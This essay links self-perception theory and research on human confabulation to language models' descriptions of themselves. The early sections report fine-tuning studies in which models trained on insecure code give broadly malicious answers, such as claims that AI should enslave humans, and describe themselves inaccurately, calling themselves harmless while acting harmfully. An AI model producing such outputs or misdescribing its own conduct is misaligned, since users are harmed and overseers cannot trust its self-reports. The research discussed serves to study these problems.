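# Weak internal cues, confabulated self-knowledge and the limits of introspection in language models

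## Self-perception theory, language models and the question that joins them

Self-perception theory is an account of how people come to know their own attitudes, developed by the social psychologist Daryl Bem in the 1960s and early 1970s. Bem argued that people often have no clear inner view of what they like, believe or feel, so they infer it much as a stranger would, from what they have done and the circumstances in which they did it. Researchers have recently begun to ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to describe their own character, and the answers raise a similar problem about where a self-description comes from.

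In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 programming tasks, each paired with an answer that contained insecure code. They then asked the model whether it was harmless or harmful in four ways: a one-word choice, a number from 0 to 10, a rating of statements about itself, and an indirect test in which the prompt said that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents always in German. The researchers varied which language went with which label. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the original model averaged 0.00 and the retrained model 0.59. After further training on secure code, the average fell to 0.08.

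A score of 0.59 is an average over many answers, so it shows a tendency rather than a fixed judgment. The change is still large, and the researchers did not show the model any samples of its bad code when they asked.

The training may have changed something inside the model, and information about that change may have reached the model's description of itself by an internal route. The model may instead have inferred that it was harmful from the fact that it writes code that endangers users. Or the training may simply have taught it to talk like a harmful character, without any detection or inference. Vaugrante and colleagues leave that last possibility open, since they studied only the model's outputs. A model's description of itself also doesn't always match its conduct. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports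 that a different model gave harmful answers after training on insecure code, yet picked the description of a well-behaved AI every time. Even the original model's 0.00 needs explaining, because developers train their assistants to be harmless and often to describe themselves that way.

### Bem's two postulates

Bem set out the theory in a 1967 paper, *Self-Perception: An Alternative Interpretation of Cognitive Dissonance Phenomena*, and stated it in its standard form in a 1972 chapter, *Self-Perception Theory*. The theory rests on two postulates.

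Bem's first claim is that people come to know their attitudes, emotions and other internal states partly by inference from their own overt behavior, the circumstances in which it occurs, or both. For example, someone may have walked to work every day for a month although a bus stops outside her door. She may never have considered whether she likes walking, but if asked, she can look back over the month and conclude that she must. The circumstances matter as much as the behavior. If the buses had been on strike, neither she nor her neighbor could infer much from the same month of walking. Bem did not hold that people learn everything about themselves in this way.

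According to the second postulate, to the extent that internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable," a person is in effectively the same position as an outside observer and has to rely on the external evidence that the observer would use. An internal cue is information about a state or disposition that reaches the self-report from inside rather than through observed behavior. A man with a severe toothache has a strong internal cue, so he does not need to notice that he is holding his jaw to know that he is in pain. If the same man is asked whether he is fond of a colleague he regularly has lunch with, he may have no such definite cue and may rely instead on the fact that he keeps going to lunch.

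This second postulate supplies what the following sections call the weak-cue condition. The weaker the internal cues, the more weight behavior should carry. Psychologists have tested this idea by comparing people who had firm prior attitudes with people who had vague ones. The condition also makes the theory easy to misread. Bem's theory does not imply that people with strong, clear feelings ignore them and infer their feelings from their behavior instead.

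According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people who act against their beliefs feel an unpleasant tension and change an attitude to relieve it. In the best-known experiment, people paid $1 to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable later rated the task more highly than people paid $20. Bem wanted to replace Festinger's explanation with one that needs no tension. A person who praised the task for only $1 can conclude, as any bystander might, that they must have liked it.

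### How a language model produces an answer

To ask whether anything like this happens in a language model, we need to know what the model has available when it answers. A large language model is a program that continues text. It handles text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the model computes P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating the process for every token in the reply.

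Because a language model draws each token at random, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, which Vaugrante and colleagues used, the model draws tokens according to its unadjusted probabilities. Since answers vary, a single reply is weak evidence about a model's tendencies, and they collected about 500 answers for each form of each question.

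The model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. In a conversation, the window usually holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text also goes into the window. Some products offer a "memory" of past conversations, which generally works by putting saved notes back into the window.

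Two sets of numbers do the computing. The weights, of which a large model has billions, come out of training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes from the weights and the current text. It computes them for each token, in a long series of layers, and the probabilities for the next token come out at the end. A user never sees the activations, but they carry a good deal of information about what the model is likely to do. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example. The researchers found a pattern in the activations of GPT-4o, another of the company's models, that was most active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, among them a war criminal and a villain in a piece of fiction. When they added this pattern to the activations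 of the ordinary model, it began to give harmful answers. When they pushed in the opposite direction in models that already gave harmful answers, the behavior declined. (The method is crude, and the altered answers sometimes lost coherence or broke off.)

If a language model has internal cues in Bem's sense, they would have to be in its activations, because a change in the weights can affect an answer only through the activations those weights produce. Researchers can find patterns in the activations with special tools, but this doesn't show whether the model uses those patterns when it answers questions about itself.

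### What lasts from one token to the next

Most current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on activations from earlier tokens when processing each new one. To avoid recomputing the activations that attention needs, the software stores them in a cache, as two lists of numbers for every token at every layer. The weights and the text determine everything in the cache, so if someone erased it mid-conversation and ran the same text through the same model, the same numbers would come back, apart from small rounding differences.

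A transformer carries forward only the text and the cached activations, which can always be recomputed from the text. A reader who has only the transcript lacks these activations, and they may hold information that the words do not show, such as which continuations the model rated as likely at each point. Even if the activations hold this information, the model may not be able to report it.

Sampling adds a random choice that the model's computation does not contain. Suppose a user asks for a color, and the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.5, "green" 0.3 and all other colors together 0.2. If the sampler draws "green", the only lasting record of that choice is the word "green" in the text. The activations cached before the draw may still reflect that blue was more likely, but they would be the same if the sampler had drawn "blue" or if a person had typed "green" into the reply.

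Now suppose the user asks why the model chose green. The model gave green a fair probability, and the activations may hold some trace of how that came about. But the choice also depended on a random number that happened to select green, and neither the text nor the cache keeps a record of that number. If the model replies that green is a restful color, the reply is reasonable but may not describe any part of how green was chosen.

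### Fine-tuning and the assistant character

A developer first trains a model on a large and varied body of text, in a stage called pretraining. The model can then continue the words of a nurse, a teenager, a con man or a Victorian novelist. Further training makes it respond consistently as one character, the helpful assistant that users meet. Weckauff and colleagues describe an account of this process called the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, later training brings out and refines one of them, and that character's traits explain much of the finished model's behavior. The account is a proposal, not an established fact about every model. It draws attention to an ambiguity in questions such as "Are you harmful?" The model replies as the assistant character, and its reply may express what such a character would be expected to say without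 reporting anything about the computation that produced it.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data, usually a much smaller and more specialized set. In the common supervised form, each example consists of a prompt and a desired reply, and training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of that reply more probable. This leaves the model with slightly different weights, but no list of the examples to look through. When a user later opens a conversation, none of the 6,000 programming tasks is in the context window.

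In the insecure-code experiments, the faulty answers came from a prepared data set, not from the model. Training presented them as the assistant's responses and made the model more likely to write similar ones. They count as the model's behavior only in an extended sense, at least until it starts producing such code itself. This complicates any comparison with Bem's walker, who did the walking and can remember it.

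In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every reply consisted only of code with a security flaw, without comment or warning. In one example, a short function copies a file and also gives every user of the computer permission to change the copy. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. These included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was fed up with their husband consider hiring a killer. On eight open-ended questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o, and the original model never did. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer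 GPT-4.1. The researchers selected the questions for this test, so these are not rates for everyday use.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Other groups have produced it without code, by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports.

A comparison within the original study bears on Bem's first postulate. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but the user in each example openly asked for code with security flaws, for instance to teach a class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned in the same way. The replies were alike but the circumstances differed, much as with the month of walking and the bus strike. The researchers hypothesize that the assistant's apparent intention in the training examples makes the difference.

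As a rule of thumb for predicting such effects, OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. An observer in Bem's sense also reasons from conduct to character, but here the researcher does the reasoning. Training might produce the same result by adjusting weights, and the resulting model might then call itself harmful without ever having weighed its conduct as evidence.

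So far, Bem's theory offers only a parallel to language models. It predicts that people will use their own behavior to judge themselves when they have little other information. A language model has the text in its context, activations that it may or may not be able to report on, and weights shaped by examples that it cannot look up. The question is whether a model with little access to its own workings also judges itself by its behavior.

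## When people infer their attitudes from their behavior

In his second postulate, Bem lists three ways an internal cue can fail. It can be weak, as when someone who hardly feels hungry at the start of lunch finishes a second sandwich and decides he was hungrier than he thought. It can be ambiguous, meaning that it fits several states. A pounding heart before a job interview, for example, could mean fear, excitement or too much coffee. Or it can be uninterpretable, meaning that the person notices it clearly but can't tell what it means. A girl about to have her first migraine may see a shimmering zigzag of light for twenty minutes and not understand it until the headache arrives.

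Bem took his explanation for unreadable internal cues from the behaviorist B. F. Skinner. Sivacek (1978) sets out the argument in *A Critical Appraisal of Self-Perception Theory*. Adults can teach a child the word for an object by pointing at it, but they can't point at anything inside the child. They can teach the words "it hurts" when they see that the child is injured. For most inner states, they have to guess from the child's behavior, and the child learns to guess in the same way. Sivacek objects that people can tell pain from pleasure without being taught, which seems right. The argument is more plausible for attitudes, which often come with no distinct sensation.

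Most experiments on Bem's theory deal with weak cues, usually in people who have no firm opinion on an issue, though a few deal with ambiguous cues.

### The $1 experiment and discounting

In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith ran the experiment in which people praised a dull task for $1 or $20, using male students at Stanford. The students spent an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of spools and then turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. All of them later rated how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to +5. Students who had not praised the tasks averaged −0.45, those paid $20 to praise them averaged −0.05, and those paid $1 averaged +1.35.

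Bem replied in a 1967 paper. He had students listen to a recording about one man's session and guess how the man would rate the tasks. They guessed +0.52 if they had heard that he accepted $1 to lie, −1.96 if he accepted $20, and −1.56 if they heard only about the tasks. The guesses were lower than the real ratings, but the guess for the man who accepted $1 was again well above the others. The students hadn't lied themselves, so they had no tension to relieve. The simulation shows that inference alone could produce the pattern, but not that the original participants reached their ratings by inference, since two people can arrive at the same answer in different ways.

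The reasoning that Bem attributed to both groups depends on discounting: if an action has an obvious outside cause, such as pay or an order, it tells us less about the person who did it. Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that half of all people like a certain task. Without pay, 80% of those who like it agree to do it, and so do 20% of those who don't. If we learn that someone agreed, the probability that she likes the task rises from 0.5 to

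0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now suppose a large payment persuades 98% of the first group and 94% of the second. The same act then leaves the probability at about 0.51, so we learn almost nothing from it. If people judge themselves as observers would, they should discount their own paid behavior in the same way.

Sivacek suspected that Bem's listeners were drawing conclusions about the request and not about the man's opinion, since a payment of $20 for a small favor suggests that the favor is unpleasant. He told some observers that chance had determined the payment, so its size no longer suggested anything about the favor. These observers' judgments differed much less between the large and small payments. Discounting doesn't predict this, because $20 is just as good a reason to lie whether or not chance set the amount. The result comes from a master's thesis, but it gives a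 good reason not to treat the match between observers and participants as proof that they reasoned alike.

The best-known evidence for discounting in self-perception comes from nursery-school children. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett chose 51 children who already liked drawing with felt-tip markers. They promised some of them a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave a third group nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the markers out during free play. The children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with about 18% for those who got a surprise certificate and 17% for those who got none.

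The surprise group makes the experiment convincing because those children got the same certificate but couldn't have been drawing to get it. Psychologists call the drop in interest the overjustification effect, and the usual explanation is that a child who expected a prize concludes that she drew to get it. But the researchers measured only how long the children drew and didn't ask them what they had concluded.

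The experiment also fits poorly with the weak-cue condition. The researchers chose these children because they liked drawing, so their internal cues ought to have been fairly strong, yet the promised award still had an effect. Wood (1982) makes a similar point about this experiment in *Retrieval of Attitude-Relevant Information From Memory*, saying that such effects occur with familiar activities as well as new ones. But she also cites work by Russell Fazio in which a reward did not reduce people's liking for a task if someone reminded them that they had done it before without a reward. Such a reminder gives people more evidence about their attitude than the latest episode alone.

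### What people remember of their earlier attitudes

Bem's critics pointed out that the real participants had information his listeners lacked. A man who found the peg task tedious presumably still knew this an hour later. If so, he didn't need to infer his opinion from what he had told someone else.

Bem and Keith McConnell answered in 1970 with an experiment on memory. Students first said how much control they thought students should have over the university's courses. A week later they wrote essays against student control. The experimenters then asked some for their current attitude and others to recall the one they had given the week before. Students who had chosen to write the essay moved toward its position. Those who tried to recall their earlier attitude gave answers that resembled the new attitudes rather than the ones they had originally given. As Wood summarizes it, people tend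 to remember their old attitudes as similar to their present ones even when they have just changed their minds.

This helps Bem, because an attitude that someone can no longer recall can't serve as a cue. But a person who changed an opinion to escape an unpleasant tension might lose track of the old opinion too. The experiment shows that people can be poor witnesses to their own opinions of a week ago, and both theories can accommodate that. (In research on choice blindness, people fail to notice a change to a choice they made only moments before.)

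Other researchers tried to separate the theories by making people more aware of their earlier attitude. If dissonance causes the change, this awareness should make the conflict with the essay more noticeable and increase the change. If people infer their attitudes from their behavior, it should strengthen the internal cue and reduce the change. Mark Snyder and Ebbe Ebbesen (1972) asked some students to organize their thoughts on student control for a few minutes before learning which side they would write on. Their results fitted self-perception better. Michael Ross and Ronald Shulman (1973) waited until after the essay, then reminded some students of the attitude they had stated a week earlier. These students changed their attitudes more, as dissonance theory predicted.

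In 1975, Greenwald argued in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* that no such experiment could decide between the two theories, because either can predict either result. Dissonance theorists had long held that people reduce tension by changing whichever belief resists least. A salient attitude may resist strongly, so dissonance theory can also predict less change. Self-perception theory is just as flexible. Suppose you see a man at a demonstration carrying a sign in favor of abortion rights, and someone tells you he is a priest and a well-known opponent of abortion. You may well decide that he feels more strongly than the ordinary marcher beside him. By the same logic, a student who remembers that she used to favor student control might treat her essay against it as stronger evidence of what she now believes.

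Greenwald thought the problem extended beyond these two experiments, because neither theory closely specifies which procedures test its concepts. When a prediction fails, the theory's defenders can always conclude that the procedure was wrong. Bem had already written that his theory would survive if observers failed to match participants, since the observers might have lacked some of the relevant information.

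Greenwald's reversal is less persuasive as a defense of the weak-cue condition. An observer can use the priest's old opinion as part of the circumstances because it is on record. But Bem's second postulate implies that someone who still feels an attitude while answering has little need to infer it. Ross and Shulman's result therefore counts somewhat against the condition, unless their reminder gave students only a record of what they had once thought, without bringing back the attitude itself.

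### Tension, and a division of territory

A more direct test of dissonance theory looks for the tension it predicts. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students an inactive capsule. They told some students that it would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and some that it would have no effect. The students then wrote essays in favor of banning inflammatory speakers from campus, either by choice or under instruction. The table gives their average attitudes to the ban, measured on a 31-point scale where higher numbers mean more support.

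| What students expected from the pill | Chose to write | Told to write |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| No effect | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| Relaxation | 13.4 | 4.7 |

In the middle row, students who had a choice moved further toward the essay's position, as in earlier studies. The effect disappeared among students who expected the pill to make them tense. Zanna and Cooper proposed that these students felt tense but blamed the pill, and so had no reason to change their opinion. Students who expected the pill to relax them changed most, presumably because they felt tense anyway and took their tension to be especially serious. Bem's account doesn't explain these differences, because people who infer their opinion only from the essay they wrote have no reason to consider the pill.

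Although the experiment supports dissonance as the reason for the change of attitude, it also supports Bem's view that people are often unsure what their feelings are about. The students apparently felt some arousal, couldn't tell where it came from, and accepted the explanation available in the situation. They used external information to interpret an ambiguous internal cue, as we would expect from his second postulate.

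Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed in 1977 that each theory was right about a different kind of behavior. They asked students which positions on a political scale they found acceptable and which they rejected. The students then wrote in support of either a position they found acceptable, though not their favorite, or one they rejected. Some of those who wrote by choice were also told that their booths might make them tense. This information eliminated the attitude change in students who wrote for a position they rejected, as the pill had done. Students who wrote for an acceptable position changed their attitudes whether or not they had been told about the booths.

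So people seem to infer their attitudes from their behavior when it falls within the range they already find acceptable, and to feel dissonance when it falls outside that range. This fits the weak-cue condition well. A moderate conservative may have no clear inner sense of how far right of center she is, so an essay she has just written can sway her judgment, but she has no such doubt about a position she rejects.

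### The 2024 replication

In these experiments, which use a procedure called induced compliance, an experimenter gets people to argue against their own view and then measures whether the view has changed. Researchers have since tried a version of this on GPT-4o. For decades, the standard finding was that people change their view more if they feel free to refuse. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based their study on a 1983 experiment that had only 10 people in each condition and reported a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations.

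In most laboratories, the students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees at their own university, supposedly for a committee that was considering the increase. In the high-choice condition, the experimenter told them that taking part was completely voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. In the low-choice condition, the experimenter told them to begin. A third group, also under high choice, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Most students had given their opinion on the fees at least a week before, and all gave it again right after writing, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree with the increase) to 9 (strongly agree).

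| Condition | Felt freedom to refuse (1–9) | Attitude after writing (1–9) | Change from earlier attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay for higher fees, high choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Essay for higher fees, low choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Neutral essay, high choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Choice made no detectable difference to the students' attitudes, although it clearly affected how free they felt. Its estimated effect on attitudes was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.11), whereas earlier reviews of induced compliance had put the typical effect at 0.5 to 0.8. But students who argued for higher fees did become more favorable to them than students who wrote on a neutral topic, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They still opposed the increase by a wide margin, and while their attitudes shifted by one point, the neutral group's also shifted by about half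 as much.

Critics replied that the low-choice students did not feel constrained enough, since their average rating of perceived choice was 4.44, close to the middle of the scale. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) compares this figure with those from earlier experiments. It was higher than usual, but nine studies had reported even more perceived choice in their low-choice condition and were still presented as support for dissonance theory. Another group of critics reanalyzed the data and found that, among students who argued for higher fees, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues answer that this is only a correlation. Students with strong views on fees may have felt less free to write the essay and also been less likely to change their minds.

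They also list the sample sizes of earlier induced-compliance studies, which give some reason to doubt the experiments described above. Zanna and Cooper averaged 10 people per condition, Fazio and his co-authors 8, Ross and Shulman 16, and Snyder and Ebbesen about 25. The replication averaged 1,274. Small studies can be right, but their estimates are erratic, and journals tend to publish the large estimates.

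The replication was aimed at dissonance theory, but its result is just as much a problem for Bem's theory. Bem explained the older findings by saying that people discount an essay they wrote under orders and take one they wrote freely as a sign of what they think. That predicts more favorable attitudes among the high-choice students than the low-choice students, which the replication did not find. Free choice may still matter in other settings, but neither theory can now rely on its effect in this kind of experiment as an established fact.

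The small effect of writing the essay still needs explaining. Vaidis and colleagues reject self-perception because students who argued for higher fees reported more discomfort and inner conflict than those with a neutral topic, and Bem's theory involves neither. But their data don't rule it out, since a student could feel uncomfortable and also infer her attitude from what she had written. Their analysis also gave no sign that the discomfort caused the change. Among high-choice students who argued for the increase, those who felt worse ended up less favorable to it. Self-persuasion is a simpler possibility. Students spent up to five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees, and they may have found some of them convincing.

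The replication's main limitation as a test of the weak-cue condition is its topic. The researchers deliberately looked for an issue that students thought important and wanted to argue against, and the average attitude beforehand was about 1.6 out of 9. These students knew very well what they thought about paying more, and Bem's theory gives little reason to expect people in that position to infer much about their attitudes from their behavior. The replication therefore can't show what happens when cues are weak.

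### People with firm and vague attitudes

A better test of the condition is to give people with clear attitudes and people with vague ones the same information about their behavior, and see whose attitudes change. Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin did this in 1981. They measured students' overall feelings about being an environmentalist and their beliefs about it, and counted an attitude as well formed if the two agreed. Later, each student filled in one of two questionnaires, which brought to mind either things they had done for the environment or things they had done against it. Among students with poorly formed attitudes, those reminded of what they had done for the environment then expressed greener views than those reminded of what they had done against it. The questionnaire made no such difference for students with well-formed attitudes.

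This study is the closest match to what Bem wrote. The experimenters varied only which behavior people had in mind, nobody argued against their own opinion, and people had little reason to feel tension. The main weakness is that Chaiken and Baldwin measured how firm the students' attitudes were but could not assign that firmness. Students with well-formed attitudes may have differed in other ways, for example by knowing more about the subject.

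Wood's experiments from the following year used a different measure of firmness and added a test of discounting. Students had two minutes to list their beliefs about preserving the environment, and they also listed specific things they had done about it. One to two weeks later, 90 of them agreed to present arguments for preservation to two people on campus. Half were offered $5 to do this, with the money lying in front of them. All 90 then gave their opinion of preservation, which nearly everyone had favored at the start.

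| | $5 | No payment |
|---|---|---|
| Listed few past actions | 4.54 | 3.05 |
| Listed many past actions | 2.76 | 2.77 |

These scores are on a 15-point scale where a higher number means a greater shift away from the cause. The payment clearly affected the opinions of students who could list few past actions, but made no difference to the opinions of those who could list many. The students who could list few also gave less weight to their own belief in preservation as a reason for agreeing, as discounting predicts. The students' explanations for why they had agreed statistically accounted for part of the effect. Few earlier studies had measured such explanations.

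Wood treats remembered beliefs and actions alike as internal information, but the distinction matters for Bem's theory. Past actions are behavior, and a friend who had watched the student recycle for years could also infer the student's attitude from them. The number of actions, not the number of beliefs, determined whether the payment had an effect. So students with many actions to recall may also have been inferring their attitude from behavior, but from years of it instead of a single afternoon, and one new act would do little to change that inference. On this reading, the experiment supports Bem's first postulate at least as well as his second.

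Holland, Verplanken and Van Knippenberg (2002), in *On the nature of attitude–behavior relations*, measured people's attitudes to Greenpeace and how strong those attitudes were. A week later they gave the same people a chance to donate to the organization, then measured their attitudes again. Strong attitudes predicted who would donate, while weak attitudes shifted afterwards to fit what the person had done. Because people chose whether to give, something else could have affected both the donation and the later attitude. Still, this is the pattern Bem's condition predicts, and it appeared two decades after the earlier studies and with a different kind of behavior.

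The weak-cue condition thus has better support than Bem's explanation of the dissonance experiments. Three studies using different measures support it, but they all concern environmental causes and are much smaller than the 2024 replication. They also vary only how firm or retrievable an attitude is. They don't test what people do with an internal signal that is strong but unreadable. For that case, the condition rests mostly on Skinner's argument about how children learn words.

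Bem also never specified how weak internal cues must be before people infer their attitudes from their behavior. As Sivacek complains, this lets a defender explain any failure by pointing to a cue that nobody had noticed. The objection is weaker against studies that compare two groups, because they need only a difference in cue strength, not a threshold. Such studies could have found that firm and vague attitudes moved equally, but they found a difference.

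A more serious difficulty is that people with vague attitudes may be easier to influence by any means, not just through their own behavior. In Wood's other experiment, 65 students read an interview in which a biology student argued against preserving the environment. Those who had listed few past actions or few beliefs changed their opinions more, even though all they had done was read the interview. When internal cues are weak, people seem to rely on whatever else is available, which may be their own behavior, someone else's argument or a sense of what they ought to think.

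## Confabulated choices and reasons in people

People with weak internal cues usually still have an answer when someone asks what they chose or why. Some of these answers are confabulations, which are sincere but false accounts of one's own choices, reasons or states that people make up without realizing it. Doctors know confabulation as a symptom of damaged memory. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes a patient called Henry who says he has been married for four months, when he has been married for 30 years. Asked how he can already have four children, he says he adopted them, which is also false. Healthy people do something similar when they explain their everyday choices.

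Suppose a shopper picks the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and says she chose it for its bright color. If she knows that isn't why, she is lying. If she says it may have been the color but she can't tell, she is guessing. If the pair did look brightest to her and she took it for that reason, she is honestly mistaken about the stockings but right about why she chose them. She confabulates only if the position swayed her and she sincerely credits the color. Bortolotti, who uses similar cases, prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounds rather than its falsity, because someone with no idea why she acted may still name the right reason by luck. This is a fair point for the study of introspection, since a lucky answer is no better evidence of self-knowledge than a false one.

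The shopper knows which pair she picked and is wrong only about why. People can also make a different mistake and be wrong about what they picked. Someone who can't say why she likes a painting may still know that she likes it. Bem's theory is mainly about how people know what they like, so false explanations alone don't show that people lack the internal cues he had in mind.

### Reasons that anyone could give

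In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passersby chose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no, often with a worried glance. The researchers had found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments.

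This striking result comes from a small study with obvious weaknesses. Some people would have taken the right-hand pair anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) takes this kind of objection further and argues that an analysis of demand characteristics undermines Nisbett and Wilson's evidence as a whole. Demand characteristics are hints in an experiment that lead people to give the answers they think the researcher wants.

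Embarrassment is a less likely explanation in another of their experiments. They had 81 students memorize word pairs, including "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, expecting that pair to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorizing the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said Tide was the best-known brand or their mother used it. Some of them were probably right, because about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it without the cue.

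Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly lead someone to make the choice, rather than looking back at the process that led to it. If you ask a friend why she enjoyed a party, she may say that she liked the people there. To give this answer, she needs only the common belief that people enjoy parties when they like the company, and perhaps a quick check that nobody she strongly dislikes was there. Such a belief is a general theory, a stock idea about how people usually behave that someone uses to answer a question about herself.

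People can also describe themselves using a general theory, a separate source that is easy to overlook. The partygoer can answer from what everyone knows about parties. She doesn't have to introspect, which means forming a correct report of her own state because that state caused the report by an internal route. She also doesn't have to recall that she danced for hours and missed the last train, the sort of evidence Bem's theory would have her use.

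If people explain themselves in this way, outsiders with the same general theories should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis center. The researchers varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, praised her academic record, said she had spilled coffee during her interview, or said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and then rated how much each detail had influenced each judgment. Observers who had not seen any file predicted these influences from a one-line description of each detail. The researchers also measured each detail's actual effect by comparing judgments of files with and without it. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means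 none.

| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent. On the other three qualities, the readers' reports had little to do with what had influenced them but still agreed closely with the observers' reports. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. This tests for privileged access, meaning access to facts about oneself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks.

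The test is a good one, but this experiment applies it crudely. Each correlation compares group averages for only five details, and each reader saw only one version of the file. A reader may have known that the spilled coffee put her off, but the averages would not show it. Critics who reanalyzed the data concluded that the readers had some access to their reasons. As with Bem's listeners, a match between observers and participants also doesn't prove that they reasoned alike.

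Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't measure how often people are wrong in general. They also limited their claim to the causes of judgments and behavior, and accepted that people know their own sensations, feelings, plans and focus of attention better than an observer does. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues in reply that skeptics who cite the stocking experiment have misjudged what introspection should be expected to reveal.

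Their article also describes an experiment that bears more directly on Bem's theory. In 1966, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people an inactive pill before a series of electric shocks and told some of them that it would cause palpitations and trembling. Those people accepted four times as much current as people who could blame such symptoms only on the shocks. Presumably they attributed their racing hearts to the pill and concluded that the shocks weren't so bad. But only 3 of the 12 the researchers interviewed reported any thought of this kind. A typical participant suggested that he had become used to shocks while building radios as a boy. If people infer their feelings from outside evidence, they don't seem to notice, and they may explain the result with a general theory. We therefore can't find out just by asking whether someone has used self-perception.

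### Swapped faces

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group had given wrong reasons, but seldom that a particular person had. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to show this for individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then put the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. On 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a hidden second card to give the participant the face they had just rejected.

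Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including every swap they pointed out in interviews afterwards raised the total to no more than 26%. They noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers then described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to those who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them were sure they would have spotted it.

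Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. People fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice, and they often give reasons for the option they did not choose. Some of the reasons could apply only to the wrong face. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde said that he liked the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photograph. Other reasons still fitted the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations equally detailed, emotional and certain whether or not there had been a swap.

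Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, this casts doubt on people's explanations of choices they really made. If we can't tell an invented explanation from an ordinary one, perhaps the ordinary ones are invented too. But similar wording is weak evidence for this, because a woman who truly chose a face for its dark hair would say much the same thing as a woman who made up that reason.

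The participants also made two separate mistakes. The first was about which face they had chosen. This was close to an honest error, because an experimenter had just handed them the photograph and photographs don't normally change when they are handed over. The second was the reason they then gave for the choice, which they confabulated. Some of them may have looked at the face in their hand and concluded that they must have liked it, which is the inference Bem describes, but from false evidence about their own behavior.

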